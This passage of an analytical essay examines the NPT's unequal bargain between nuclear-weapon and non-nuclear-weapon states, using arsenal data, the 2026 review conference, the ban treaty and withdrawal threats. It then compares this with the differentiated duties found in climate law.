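By Ford's figures, the American arsenal peaked at 32,500 warheads in 1967, the year before the treaty opened for signature. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until 1980, when it reached 36,300 and the American one stood at 24,300, a combined total of about 60,600. According to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, all nine nuclear-armed states together had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, about four-fifths fewer than the two superpowers had in 1980.

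The total is still falling, but only because states are dismantling retired warheads. Of the 12,187 warheads, SIPRI counts 9,745 in military stockpiles, available for use, including 4,012 deployed with operational forces. Both numbers grew during 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). Once the retired warheads are gone, the total will rise too unless that growth stops.

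Negotiations have also stalled. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, writes that the two countries have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972 and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating any. Russia has offered to respect the old limits for another year. The United States has proposed "strategic stability talks" among several powers, covering transparency, risk reduction and testing. China's head of disarmament said in April that his country "has no interest" in the talks because he saw them as a way to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others. A Russian deputy foreign minister said after the review conference that the conditions for a serious dialogue were lacking.

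That conference, held in April and May 2026, gave more direct evidence of the five governments' intentions. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that they forced the removal of passages that would have committed them to begin "negotiations on disarmament", or even to discuss disarmament urgently. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the remaining draft called for "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

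Kimball concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. For 2026 this is hard to dispute even on the narrower reading, which requires only an honest effort to negotiate. Russia's offer and the American proposal are some evidence of effort, but the five also refused to restate a duty already in the treaty. Earlier decades should be judged less harshly. Washington and Moscow did end the arms race of the 1960s, and they negotiated limits and then deep cuts, though the Soviet build-up continued for twelve years after signature, which is hard to call "early". They never opened talks with the other three on eliminating nuclear weapons.

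### The defence of the five

Ford thinks anyone who had predicted the American reductions two decades earlier would have seemed mad. The American war plan of 1960 provided for an attack with 3,500 weapons, and planners estimated that full execution of the 1961 plan would kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. A world with a fifth of the warheads is safer in at least one respect, however lawyers classify the process that produced it. Roscini accepts that unilateral cuts can also count as effective measures.

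The treaty's role in these cuts is less clear. Arsenals grew for a decade after the NPT entered into force, and most of the cuts came as the Cold War was ending, when both superpowers had other reasons to make them. The cuts also left the inequality in place, because a nuclear-weapon state has the same legal privilege with 4,000 warheads as with 32,000, while the non-nuclear-weapon states are still bound by their promise to have none.

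The other part of the defence is that Article VI binds everyone. Ford argues that if failing to negotiate is a breach, most of the world is in breach, because hardly any government is working on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. He adds that a duty to end arms races implies a duty to prevent new ones, so a state that tolerates proliferation by its neighbours is also neglecting Article VI. These points are reasonable for conventional forces and for states such as North Korea, but they are much weaker for existing nuclear arsenals, because non-nuclear-weapon states have no warheads to give up. Roscini says it would make little sense for them to negotiate nuclear disarmament among themselves, and Dhanapala likewise thinks a shared duty need not be equal.

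Some of the states to which the five nuclear-weapon states owe disarmament do not want all of it, which further complicates the critics' case. Harries shows from the archives that in the 1960s West Germany and Japan pressed the superpowers to commit to disarming while asking the United States for nuclear protection. Many American allies still depend on that protection, so when they call for disarmament at a review conference, the nuclear-weapon states have some reason to doubt that they want it soon.

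### The exchange as a contract

Suppose a buyer pays the full price of a house at signing and lets an inspector confirm the payment every year. The seller promises to pursue a handover in good faith. The contract sets no handover date, appoints nobody to check on the seller's efforts, and gives the buyer no refund if the seller stays.

The non-nuclear-weapon states gave up nuclear weapons when they joined the treaty, and IAEA inspectors check that they comply. A state that the Security Council judges to have broken its commitment can lose the treaty's help with nuclear energy. The five nuclear-weapon states promised to act later, with no deadline, and neither the IAEA nor any other body is responsible for judging whether they negotiate in good faith. Dhanapala calls theirs a "vague and unverified promise".

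Commentators disagree about whether the treaty was an exchange. Joyner's book on the NPT describes it as a "quid pro quo contract", and the Arms Control Association, in a hostile review, concedes that Articles IV and VI were added only after non-nuclear-weapon states joined the talks. Ford maintains on the New Paradigms Forum that American and Soviet negotiators refused to make the duties of nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states "reciprocally conditional". In a piece for the Hudson Institute, he adds that stopping the spread of the bomb served all the parties, and "the non-nuclear weapons states perhaps most of all".

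Ford's second point means that the comparison with the house needs correcting. Japan and South Korea each benefited from the other's renunciation of nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear-weapon states therefore received each other's promises, under inspection, at once, and in this respect they got what they bargained for. Ford's first point helps the five nuclear-weapon states less than he supposes. If the duties are not conditional on each other, a non-nuclear-weapon state may not stop performing its own because a nuclear-weapon state has failed to perform. That is still a bargain, though one with a weak remedy. The drafters also showed that it was a bargain by creating the review conferences, which Harries finds were meant partly to compensate the non-nuclear-weapon states for their sacrifice.

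In commercial contracts, a party that must perform first usually protects itself by paying in instalments or keeping a right to cancel. The nearest equivalent in the NPT was its initial term of twenty-five years. Western allies had insisted on a limit. Italy's ambassador called a permanent treaty an "iron corset", and West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, cited his responsibility to younger Germans. When the term ended, a majority could have renewed the treaty for several fixed periods and asked to see results before each one ended.

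In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent, giving up the prospect of such a reckoning. According to Dhanapala, supporters of the extension argued that only a permanent treaty could assure disarmament, and the conference would never have agreed to it without the promises that accompanied it. This repeated the exchange of 1968. The non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the time limit at once, and in return received more promises that nobody could enforce.

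The non-nuclear states had less leverage than this account may suggest. Harries argues that for most states an unfair NPT is much better than none, and if the treaty had lapsed, each of them would have had to worry about its neighbours. The five nuclear-weapon states knew this, so a threat to let it lapse would not have been very credible. The non-nuclear states would have risked much less with a short renewal, which would have kept every promise in force while leaving the next renewal open. But it would also have left some doubt about what would happen when the period ended, and states that feared a neighbour's ambitions had reason to want that doubt removed.

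Since 1995, states dissatisfied with progress on disarmament have had only poor remedies left. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto an amendment that would add a deadline. A state may withdraw over extraordinary events, but Sweden failed in the 1960s to have slow disarmament recognised as a ground for withdrawal. States can also refuse to agree to a final document at a review conference. In 1967 British officials planned to tell West Germany that these conferences would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Myrdal asked the Geneva committee what should happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory, but the treaty contains no answer.

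## What has unequal treatment cost the NPT in legitimacy?

Governments that resent the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states have few legal remedies, but they can stay outside the NPT, refuse stricter inspection, threaten to leave, write a different treaty or withhold agreement at review conferences. Governments have done all of these, though not always because of the inequality. Resentment seems to have reduced cooperation on new rules considerably, but compliance with the ban on acquiring weapons very little.

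### States that never joined

India has complained most directly. After it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He asked why India should give up a source of power that the treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states meant to keep.

India's conduct fits the complaint about unequal treatment, because it objected to the inequality during the negotiations and has never joined the treaty. But it also had a security motive. *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a 2013 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, says that Indian elites often cite China's nuclear weapons as a reason why India needed its own. The two motives are hard to separate, because India fears China as a rival and the treaty also favours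 China.

The other absentees are weaker evidence of resentment. Low's *Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* lists Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan alongside India. Pakistan has long tied its position to India's. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily campaign for the right to keep them. South Sudan became independent only in 2011.

India later obtained much of the civilian nuclear trade it had given up by staying out of the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, normally requires a buyer without nuclear-weapon status to put all its nuclear material under inspection. The group exempted India in September 2008 at American urging. India could now buy reactors and uranium for its civilian sites while its weapons programme stayed closed to inspectors. In return, it separated its civilian sites from its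 military ones, accepted inspection at the civilian sites and reaffirmed its voluntary halt on nuclear testing.

India's exemption brought more of its nuclear industry under inspection. But non-nuclear-weapon states had renounced the bomb in exchange for peaceful nuclear cooperation, among other things, and India received that cooperation while keeping its weapons. The exemption also weakened the argument that a fixed cut-off date leaves states no reason to test, because India tested, faced three decades of restrictions and then gained an arrangement that no other state outside the treaty had.

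### Resistance to stricter inspection

A party can refuse the Additional Protocol and its wider inspections without breaking any rule, so it can act on resentment with little penalty. Knopf reports in his Belfer Center brief that non-nuclear-weapon states object to taking on new duties, such as the protocol or limits on producing nuclear fuel, while the five nuclear-weapon states have not carried out the original bargain. He considers this sense of unfairness the strongest reason to expect slow disarmament to harm non-proliferation. Psychological research finds that people who feel cheated may react strongly, and he thinks governments might withhold cooperation even when the spread of weapons would hurt them too.

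Brazil's 2008 defence strategy said that the country would accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has not concluded an additional protocol, which would allow stricter inspection. Unequal treatment may not be its only reason, since Brazil has an enrichment industry and a naval reactor programme that it might want to keep inspectors away from in any case. Most parties to the NPT have brought a protocol into force despite the inequality, so the grievance has slowed the spread of stricter inspection but not stopped it.

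### North Korea's exit and Iran's threats

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which Low dates to 2003. It blamed American hostility and pressure from the IAEA, and it later tested nuclear weapons. A fairer treaty would probably not have kept North Korea in. The usual count of 191 parties still includes it, because the other parties have never agreed on whether it has legally left.

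The parties' handling of North Korea since then has also caused resentment. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the president of the 2026 review conference dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons from the final draft, apparently because Russia objected. Japan and South Korea were among the states most unhappy about the omission. Both have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons while a neighbour broke the same promise, yet they could not get any criticism of it into the text.

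Iran is still a party to the NPT, but its lawmakers have registered ten proposals to withdraw, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, citing Al Jazeera. On 4 October 2026 a member of the parliament's board said withdrawal was on the agenda. The foreign ministry's spokesman said Iran would keep its treaty obligations as long as it remained a member, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. Parliament will pass a bill only after a state-level decision to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

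The Iranian politicians who want to leave the treaty mainly cite war and sanctions. *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), by the state broadcaster Press TV, reports that a senior member of parliament questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran also complains of unequal treatment. According to the United Nations, its delegate told the 2026 conference that the American, British and French refusal to eliminate their arsenals was a "manifest violation". But Iran made that complaint for decades without leaving, and its threats to leave became serious only after the bombing. These threats are better evidence that Iran doubts the treaty protects it than that it can no longer tolerate the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states.

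### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone

In 2017 many of the dissatisfied states wrote a treaty without a privileged group. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bars its parties from developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. They also may not allow anyone to deploy such weapons on their territory, according to a 2025 United Nations notice, *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third*. Evans's doctoral thesis, *Assessing the Theoretical and Practical Impact of the Treaty on the Prohibition* (2021), stresses that these bans apply to all states without discrimination.

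A nuclear-armed state can join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons before it disarms. It must then submit, within 60 days, a legally binding plan for the verified and irreversible elimination of its weapons, and destroy them by a deadline that the parties set (text reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Article VI of the NPT requires no such plan.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Low reports that the United States and its allies protested against the negotiations, and that the five nuclear-weapon states say the treaty ignores international security and regional disputes. Nikki Haley, then the American ambassador to the United Nations, asked, "Is there anyone who thinks that North Korea would ban nuclear weapons?" The five say they remain committed to Article VI of the NPT, but they do not accept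 the ban treaty as the disarmament agreement that the article mentions.

Membership of the nuclear weapons ban treaty has grown slowly. Low counted 66 parties in September 2022, and the UN notice listed 73 in February 2025. When the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, it had 75 parties, and 26 more states had signed but not ratified, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). Between 120 and 130 states regularly voted for the treaty in the UN General Assembly up to 2021, which means many of its supporters have not become parties. The Marshall Islands, which had taken three nuclear-armed states to court, abstained in 2021. So did Singapore, which worried about conflicts with other treaties.

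The ban treaty shows that many governments reject the five states' privilege, but joining it requires little new from most of them. Ireland, for example, had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT and hosts no other country's. The ban treaty's members have also stayed in the NPT. At the ban treaty's 2026 review conference, participants described the two treaties as complementary, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Vietnam's ambassador, Do Hung Viet, who had presided over the failed NPT conference in May, called there for more states to join the ban. These governments want the NPT's ban to apply to every state, including the five it exempts.

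South Africa, which once had nuclear weapons, presided over the ban treaty's review conference. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) reports that its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejected the argument that international tension justifies delaying disarmament. The delegates had until 4 December to agree on a plan for the next five years, but their decisions will not bind any nuclear-armed state. Evans concluded in 2021 that the treaty's practical effect had so far been limited, and the membership figures since then give little reason to revise that conclusion.

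### Three conferences without agreement

The NPT's parties last agreed on a substantive review document in 2010. Their review conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without one, the first time this had happened at three conferences in a row.

At the 2015 NPT review conference, the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. At the next one, in 2022, Russia blocked agreement over references to Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russian forces occupy. This suggests that resentment of the five nuclear-weapon states did not cause these failures, because each refusal came from one of the five, over a regional conflict, and not from a state without nuclear weapons. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) argues that both disputes hid wide disappointment with weak drafts. But because the United States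 and Russia blocked the drafts, the disappointed states never had to decide whether to do so themselves.

The immediate dispute in 2026 was over a paragraph under which Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The word "never" goes further than the NPT, which binds a state only while it remains a party. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. Viet decided not to put the draft to the conference, so no government had to reject it openly. According to the United Nations, the American delegate said his country had been ready to accept the text and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage.

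Weakened language on disarmament was a second source of discontent. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed on much else, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals. The United Nations compared the first and final drafts and found that the final one omitted criticism of nuclear modernisation, a reference to pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, and a statement that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. That statement would have answered the complaint that the 1995 extension made the privilege permanent.

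The final draft also reduced the scrutiny that the five would face. Earlier versions had them present reports on their disarmament record for interactive discussion in every review cycle. According to Elbahtimy, the last version limited the reporting to the next cycle, dropped the requirement for interactive discussion and moved the reports to a "private plenary", which probably meant a session without civil society groups. When the main document failed, the United States proposed saving the section on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. Chatham House reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked this. China's delegate argued that the conference could not pick one part out of a package.

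This second grievance probably did not cause the failure. Elbahtimy thought agreement was within reach until the end. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained afterwards that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility, but none of these six is known to have been ready to block the draft over disarmament. Their side was in the majority on the nuclear test ban and kept support for it in the text despite American objections. The discontent did make states less eager to adopt the document. Elbahtimy found "widespread indifference" to its adoption among the treaty's traditional supporters, who might otherwise have pressed both sides harder for a compromise.

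Some observers think the conference might have failed even without the quarrel over Iran. Chatham House points to the disputes over North Korea and Zaporizhzhia. British Pugwash's *Looking back at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) blames an extremely difficult political context and finds some positive signs. The 1985 conference supports this emphasis on politics. Arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had recently bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq, yet Washington and Moscow worked together and the conference reached consensus. The inequality in weapons was much larger then than in 2026, so it cannot by itself explain the 2026 failure.

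Repeated failure still damages the treaty, whatever its causes. The next conference will meet in 2031, so the parties will have gone at least 21 years without jointly renewing their commitments. Christopher King, the secretary-general of the 2026 conference, warned beforehand that after a third failure the treaty "might not implode overnight" but could unravel over time, according to The Straits Times' *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars*.

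### Does disarmament win support for non-proliferation?

If resentment weakens the NPT, progress on disarmament should strengthen it, but researchers disagree about whether it does. In "Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation" (*International Security*), Knopf sorted the arguments for and against this idea into five groups: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He compared the arguments in each group to see where they applied, but did not test the idea on a dataset.

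Knopf distinguishes two ways the conduct of the five nuclear-weapon states could matter. It might directly lead another state to build a bomb, or it might make other states less willing to help enforce the rules, which would leave a would-be proliferator with fewer obstacles. He concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation, but in the Belfer Center brief he expects the effect to be modest. He reasons in part that some link probably exists because the claim of "no link" fails in some cases, as with India and China. But a counterexample shows only that a link is possible in one case, not how common or strong such links are.

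Kroenig's *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (2016) takes the opposite view, arguing that security, economic and political factors drive other states' decisions and that American nuclear posture explains little or none of the remaining variation. Knopf had already replied to arguments of this kind, writing that non-nuclear-weapon states care less about the number of warheads than about policies that show whether the five intend to keep nuclear weapons for good. He thought American ratification of the test ban treaty would be an especially strong signal.

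Kroenig's argument weakens the idea that American weapons directly cause other states to build their own more than it weakens the idea that unfairness reduces cooperation. A government that has no interest in a bomb can still refuse wider inspections out of resentment. But Knopf's reply makes his own claim hard to test, because the five nuclear-weapon states have sent few of the signals he has in mind. The United States, for example, still has not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

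Stephen Rademaker, a former US assistant secretary of state, saw President Obama's support for disarmament as a test of whether such support would win cooperation from other states. He told a 2012 congressional hearing (House Armed Services Committee, *Nonproliferation and Disarmament*, 2013) that after three and a half years it had brought no more cooperation than before, and in some cases less. That was a short test, and Rademaker was a critic of the policy. Thomas Graham, who had represented President Clinton on arms control, told the same hearing that other states had accepted permanent second-class military status in return for disarmament, and that their first demand was a test ban. He saw a "substantial possibility" that the NPT would not hold together unless the five nuclear-weapon states kept their side of the bargain better. Fourteen years later, they have not done so, and no further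 state has withdrawn from the treaty.

Some critics fear that disarmament could cause proliferation. Rademaker argued that American nuclear protection has kept rich, technically advanced allies from building their own weapons. Kori Schake of the Hoover Institution added that most of the thirty or so countries able to run a weapons programme are close American allies that have chosen not to. She warned that a cut to about 300 deployed American warheads might tempt others to match that number. Knopf, who has studied security guarantees, found that allies judge a guarantee less by the size of the arsenal than by their relationship with Washington, the extent of defence cooperation and the chance to be consulted. On that evidence, an American government could probably cut its arsenal safely if it kept its allies' trust, but a quarrel with them could undo the guarantee even if the arsenal stayed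 the same size.

### Does the NPT itself restrain states?

Simply comparing members with non-members cannot settle whether the NPT works, because states that never wanted nuclear weapons had the least reason to stay out. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, adjusted statistically for this self-selection and found that states that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Such methods can adjust only for differences that researchers can estimate, and a government's secret intentions are hard to estimate. The finding also concerns membership as a whole, so it does not show that the treaty needed a privileged group to work.

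The historical record is also encouraging. Analysts in the 1960s predicted that 20 to 25 states could soon have nuclear weapons, and nine have them now. Scheinman (2021) points out that the number was the same in 2021 as thirty years earlier, since South Africa had given up its weapons and North Korea had acquired some. He attributes this to several causes, including the treaty's rules, cooperation among the major powers and American security guarantees. Most of these causes worked together, so it is hard to say how many more states would have built a bomb without the NPT.

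### The defence of the privilege

The NPT preserved the inequality between the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and all other states, but its defenders say that this inequality already existed. No treaty could have made the five equal to states without nuclear weapons, and they probably would not have joined one that required them to disarm at once. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons supports this argument, because it offers the equality that critics wanted and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

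*The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) observes that defenders also cite the treaty's near-universal membership. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, accepts this but doubts the treaty's authority and its capacity to deliver disarmament. A treaty can have both near-universal membership and weak authority, since a government may stay in a treaty it resents if leaving would be worse.

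On the security argument, leaving the NPT would usually be worse for a state than staying. Two rival neighbours without the bomb might each like to be the only one to have it, but each would rather neither had it than both, and most fears being the only one without it. Under the NPT, both agree not to build the bomb, and inspectors reassure each that the other is keeping its word. If one left in protest at the American arsenal, the United States would lose little, but the neighbour would have a new reason to arm. The inequality between these two states and the five nuclear-weapon states does not change that calculation.

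The treaty offers a state less protection when its rival is one of the five or outside the treaty. Membership would not have protected India from China's weapons, and Iran's membership did not prevent attacks by the United States and Israel. Some other states with such rivals, such as Japan and South Korea, rely on an American guarantee. For most other members, their neighbours' restraint matters more than protesting against the five. They can still express their resentment by refusing a new inspection agreement or joining the ban treaty, because neither step releases their neighbours from the promise not to build a bomb.

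## How does climate law place heavier duties on capable states?

Climate law requires capable states to cut emissions more deeply than other states, lead them, and pay part of their costs. Under the Framework Convention, what poor countries do also depends partly on whether rich ones pay, and the NPT has no equivalent provision.

### Targets for a list of states

The Convention sorts its parties with two lists. Annex I names the developed countries and the former communist states that were moving to market economies, while Annex II names only developed countries. Every party must publish an inventory of its emissions and run a programme to limit them. Annex I parties must also adopt policies that limit their emissions, with the aim of returning them to 1990 levels, and Annex II parties must give financial help. The International Court of Justice found all these duties legally binding in its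 climate opinion of July 2025, according to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

The Kyoto Protocol turned the general duty of Annex I parties into numerical targets, but set none for China and India, however much they emitted. The targets averaged a cut of five per cent and ranged from a cut of eight per cent for the European Community to a permitted increase of ten per cent for Iceland. Each target set an emissions budget for the five years from 2008 to 2012. A state that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had to cut by eight per cent could emit an average of 92 million tonnes a year, or 460 million over the whole period.

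In December 2012 the parties adopted a second round of targets for some of the listed states, covering 2013–2020. These targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. The parties have not agreed on any targets since. The Court nevertheless held that the Protocol remains in force, so a state that missed its target may still have committed a wrongful act.

### The duty to lead under the Paris Agreement

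The Paris Agreement does not assign emissions budgets. Under Article 2.2, the parties will implement the agreement to reflect common but differentiated responsibilities "in the light of different national circumstances". Article 4 applies that principle to emissions and Article 9 applies it to finance, in wording of varying strength.

| Duty | Who has it | Verb in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Communicate a pledge every five years | Every party | "shall" |
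| Make each pledge stronger than the last and as ambitious as possible | Every party, according to its responsibilities and capabilities | "will" |
| Set absolute targets for the whole economy | Developed countries | "should" |
| Move towards economy-wide targets over time | Developing countries | "are encouraged" |
| Provide finance to developing countries | Developed countries | "shall" |

An absolute target limits the tonnes a country emits. The usual alternative limits emissions per unit of economic output, which is easier for a growing country to meet. If its economy doubles while emissions per unit fall by 40 per cent, its total emissions still rise by 20 per cent. Article 4.4 says developed countries "should" adopt absolute targets, under which permitted emissions do not rise with the economy. That wording is weaker than the "shall" that requires every party to make a pledge.

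The Court read "will" in Article 4.3 as prescriptive and held that each party must do its utmost to make its pledge reflect its highest possible ambition. This rejected some governments' argument that each party may put whatever it likes in its pledge. All the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The standard for judging a pledge varies with the party's past emissions, level of development and circumstances.

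However, no international body applies that standard to individual pledges. Wewerinke-Singh and Mead point out that the Agreement has no procedure for reviewing whether a state's contribution is adequate or fair. Under rules adopted in 2018, each party must explain why it considers its pledge fair and ambitious. The global stocktake, a separate review held every five years, adds up the parties' efforts but does not divide the shortfall among them. A developed country therefore has a heavier duty than others, but it largely decides for itself how much that duty requires.

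### Paying for other states to comply

Article 4.3 of the Convention (United Nations, 1992) obliges Annex II parties to pay the "agreed full costs" that developing countries incur in reporting. They must also pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of measures such as cutting emissions, which means the extra cost of the cleaner choice. For example, if a developing country builds a $600 million wind farm instead of a $500 million coal plant with the same output, the incremental cost is $100 million. The country itself pays the $500 million it would have spent on the coal plant.

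The word "agreed" limits this promise, because a developing country must agree a measure with the body that runs the Convention's financial mechanism before a country such as Germany has to pay for it. The duties to provide other help are less exact. Annex II parties must help particularly vulnerable countries meet the costs of adapting to climate change, but the text does not say what share they must cover. They must also take "all practicable steps" to promote and finance, "as appropriate", access to technology.

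Article 9 of the Paris Agreement continues the duty to provide finance, and the Court confirmed that this duty is binding. The article sets no amount, but the Court held that finance must reach a level that allows the parties to achieve the Agreement's goals. It also held that one can judge this level by factors including the capacity of developed states and the needs of developing ones. A token payment would not be enough, but people applying these factors in good faith could still arrive at very different sums.

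Governments have set the sums for climate finance in separate political decisions. Developed countries promised to jointly mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly expressed "serious concern" that they had not yet done so, in a resolution reproduced in the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). In November 2024 the parties to the Paris Agreement set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. Because these goals are collective, no country has a fixed share to pay.

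### Article 4.7: no money, less action

Under Article 4.7 of the Convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their own commitments on finance and technology. Developing countries' implementation will also take full account of development and ending poverty as their "first and overriding priorities."

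The words "will depend" in Article 4.7 can be read as an obvious forecast that a government without money or engineers will do less, or as a condition that excuses a developing country to the extent that the promised help has not come. The Court's reading of "will" in the Paris Agreement gives the second reading some support. But "will" there describes what each party's pledge must contain, whereas in Article 4.7 it describes how far developing countries' performance will follow that of developed countries. The Court lists Article 4.7 among the provisions that express the duty to cooperate, which is consistent with both readings.

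Even if the article is read as a condition, a shortfall in funding excuses only the work left unfunded. Suppose a developing country has agreed to build ten wind farms and donors pay the incremental cost of four. The country has a good excuse for not building the other six, but none for failing to build those four or to file an emissions inventory that donors have fully funded. The clause on poverty might give it a further excuse if it had to spend the money set aside for its own share of the cost on famine relief.

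Non-nuclear-weapon states never obtained such a clause. An NPT with an equivalent of Article 4.7 would make the extent to which they accept inspection depend on progress in disarmament. In the earlier house-sale comparison, this would let the buyer hold back part of the price until the seller started to move out.

Article 4.7 gives developing countries uneven leverage, though. Tuvalu, a small island state, emits so little that withholding climate action would have almost no effect on global emissions, and rising seas threaten it more than they threaten its donors. A large developing country could do serious harm by withholding action, but it is also more likely to be able to pay for that action itself. The article also does not name anyone to decide whether developed countries have met their commitments.

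The Paris Agreement ties developing countries' action to support more loosely. Article 4.5 requires that they receive support and recognises that more of it will allow them to be more ambitious, but they must make a pledge whether or not they receive it. Many have reintroduced the condition in their pledges by setting one target that they will meet alone and a deeper one that they will meet only with outside help.

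### Past emissions and present means

In 1992, the two grounds for a heavier duty, past emissions and present capability, applied mainly to the same countries. The Convention's preamble notes that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and those countries were also the richest.

The former communist states were the main exception, because they had emitted a great deal but had little money. The Convention required them to limit emissions but not to fund other states. The two annexes therefore partly separate past emissions from wealth as grounds for heavier duties. But neither annex covers a state that has become rich without a long history of heavy emissions.

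Ukraine, once a centre of Soviet coal and steel production, has emitted far more in total than Singapore, but Singapore is many times richer per person. Ukraine would therefore bear the heavier duty if duties were based on past contribution, and Singapore would if they were based on present capability. Ukraine is in Annex I and had a Kyoto target, while Singapore is in neither annex and had no target.

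A state's share of emissions cuts can depend greatly on whether it is based on past emissions or income. Suppose an old industrial state and a newly rich one must together cut 100 million tonnes. The old industrial state produced 80 per cent of their combined past emissions but now has 30 per cent of their combined income. It would have to cut 80 million tonnes if shares were based on past emissions, 30 million if they were based on income, and 55 million if the two counted equally. Other weightings could give any figure between 30 and 80 million, so a principle that includes both past emissions and income without weighting them does not determine the state's share within that range.

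Climate law does not specify how to weigh the factors that determine a country's fair share. Wewerinke-Singh and Mead find that the treaties have never listed the criteria. In negotiations, governments have referred to past or current emissions, totals or amounts per person, financial and technical capacity, and stage of development. The starting date also affects how much responsibility each country bears for past emissions. The Court cites an estimate by the UN's climate science panel that 58 per cent of all human emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2019 occurred before 1990. Counting only from 1990 leaves out more than half of these emissions, which mostly favours countries that industrialised early.

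### The Court's standard of care

The International Court of Justice also found that customary law, separately from the climate treaties, requires every state to use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent significant harm to the climate system. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state breaches it by taking too little care, even if nobody can show that its own emissions caused a particular flood. Because the duty rests on custom, it also binds states that never joined the climate treaties or have left them. The Court said these states have to show that their policies meet the duty.

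Climate law requires more care from states with greater means. The Court held that developed states must take more demanding measures, but that limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption". If affordable equipment can find methane leaks from gas pipelines, then by the Court's reasoning a rich gas producer should use it. A very poor state that lacks the staff to act on the readings might not be in breach if it didn't, but it would still have to do what it can.

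The Court said that more is required of a state as its capacity grows and that its status as developed or developing "is not static", so the label "developed" does not settle how heavy its duties are. The Court described a range of states, from the most developed, with large past emissions and ample means, to the least developed, with little of either. In between are states that have grown considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to act. The Court did not name any of these states. The NPT, by contrast, sorts states into fixed classes.

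Wassim Dbouk, a legal specialist and climate negotiator, argues in ReliefWeb's *Whose Responsibility?* that the Court acknowledged historical responsibility but gave it no clear legal effect. In practice, he writes, a state's duties depend on its present capability. He thinks this treats existing inequalities as a neutral starting point, although the same history that produced the emissions also produced the wealth. It also weakens poor countries' claims for money, because a state can more easily present a payment as aid if it pays because it is rich than if it owes the money for harm it caused.

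The criticism is partly right. Dbouk relies mainly on the passage about customary law, but the Court did name past emissions when explaining how to judge pledges under the Paris Agreement. However, it gave no method for counting them, and it named only capacity and need when discussing the level of finance. The Court could fairly answer that the General Assembly asked about general obligations, not each state's share. Dbouk accepts that the request was broad but says it left the judges free to explain how the two grounds interact.

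Small island states want fast cuts from every large emitter, including newly rich ones, and a capability test helps them demand those cuts. They also want money for damage that past emissions have already made likely, and that claim depends on counting historical responsibility.

### The Montreal Protocol: one ban, two dates

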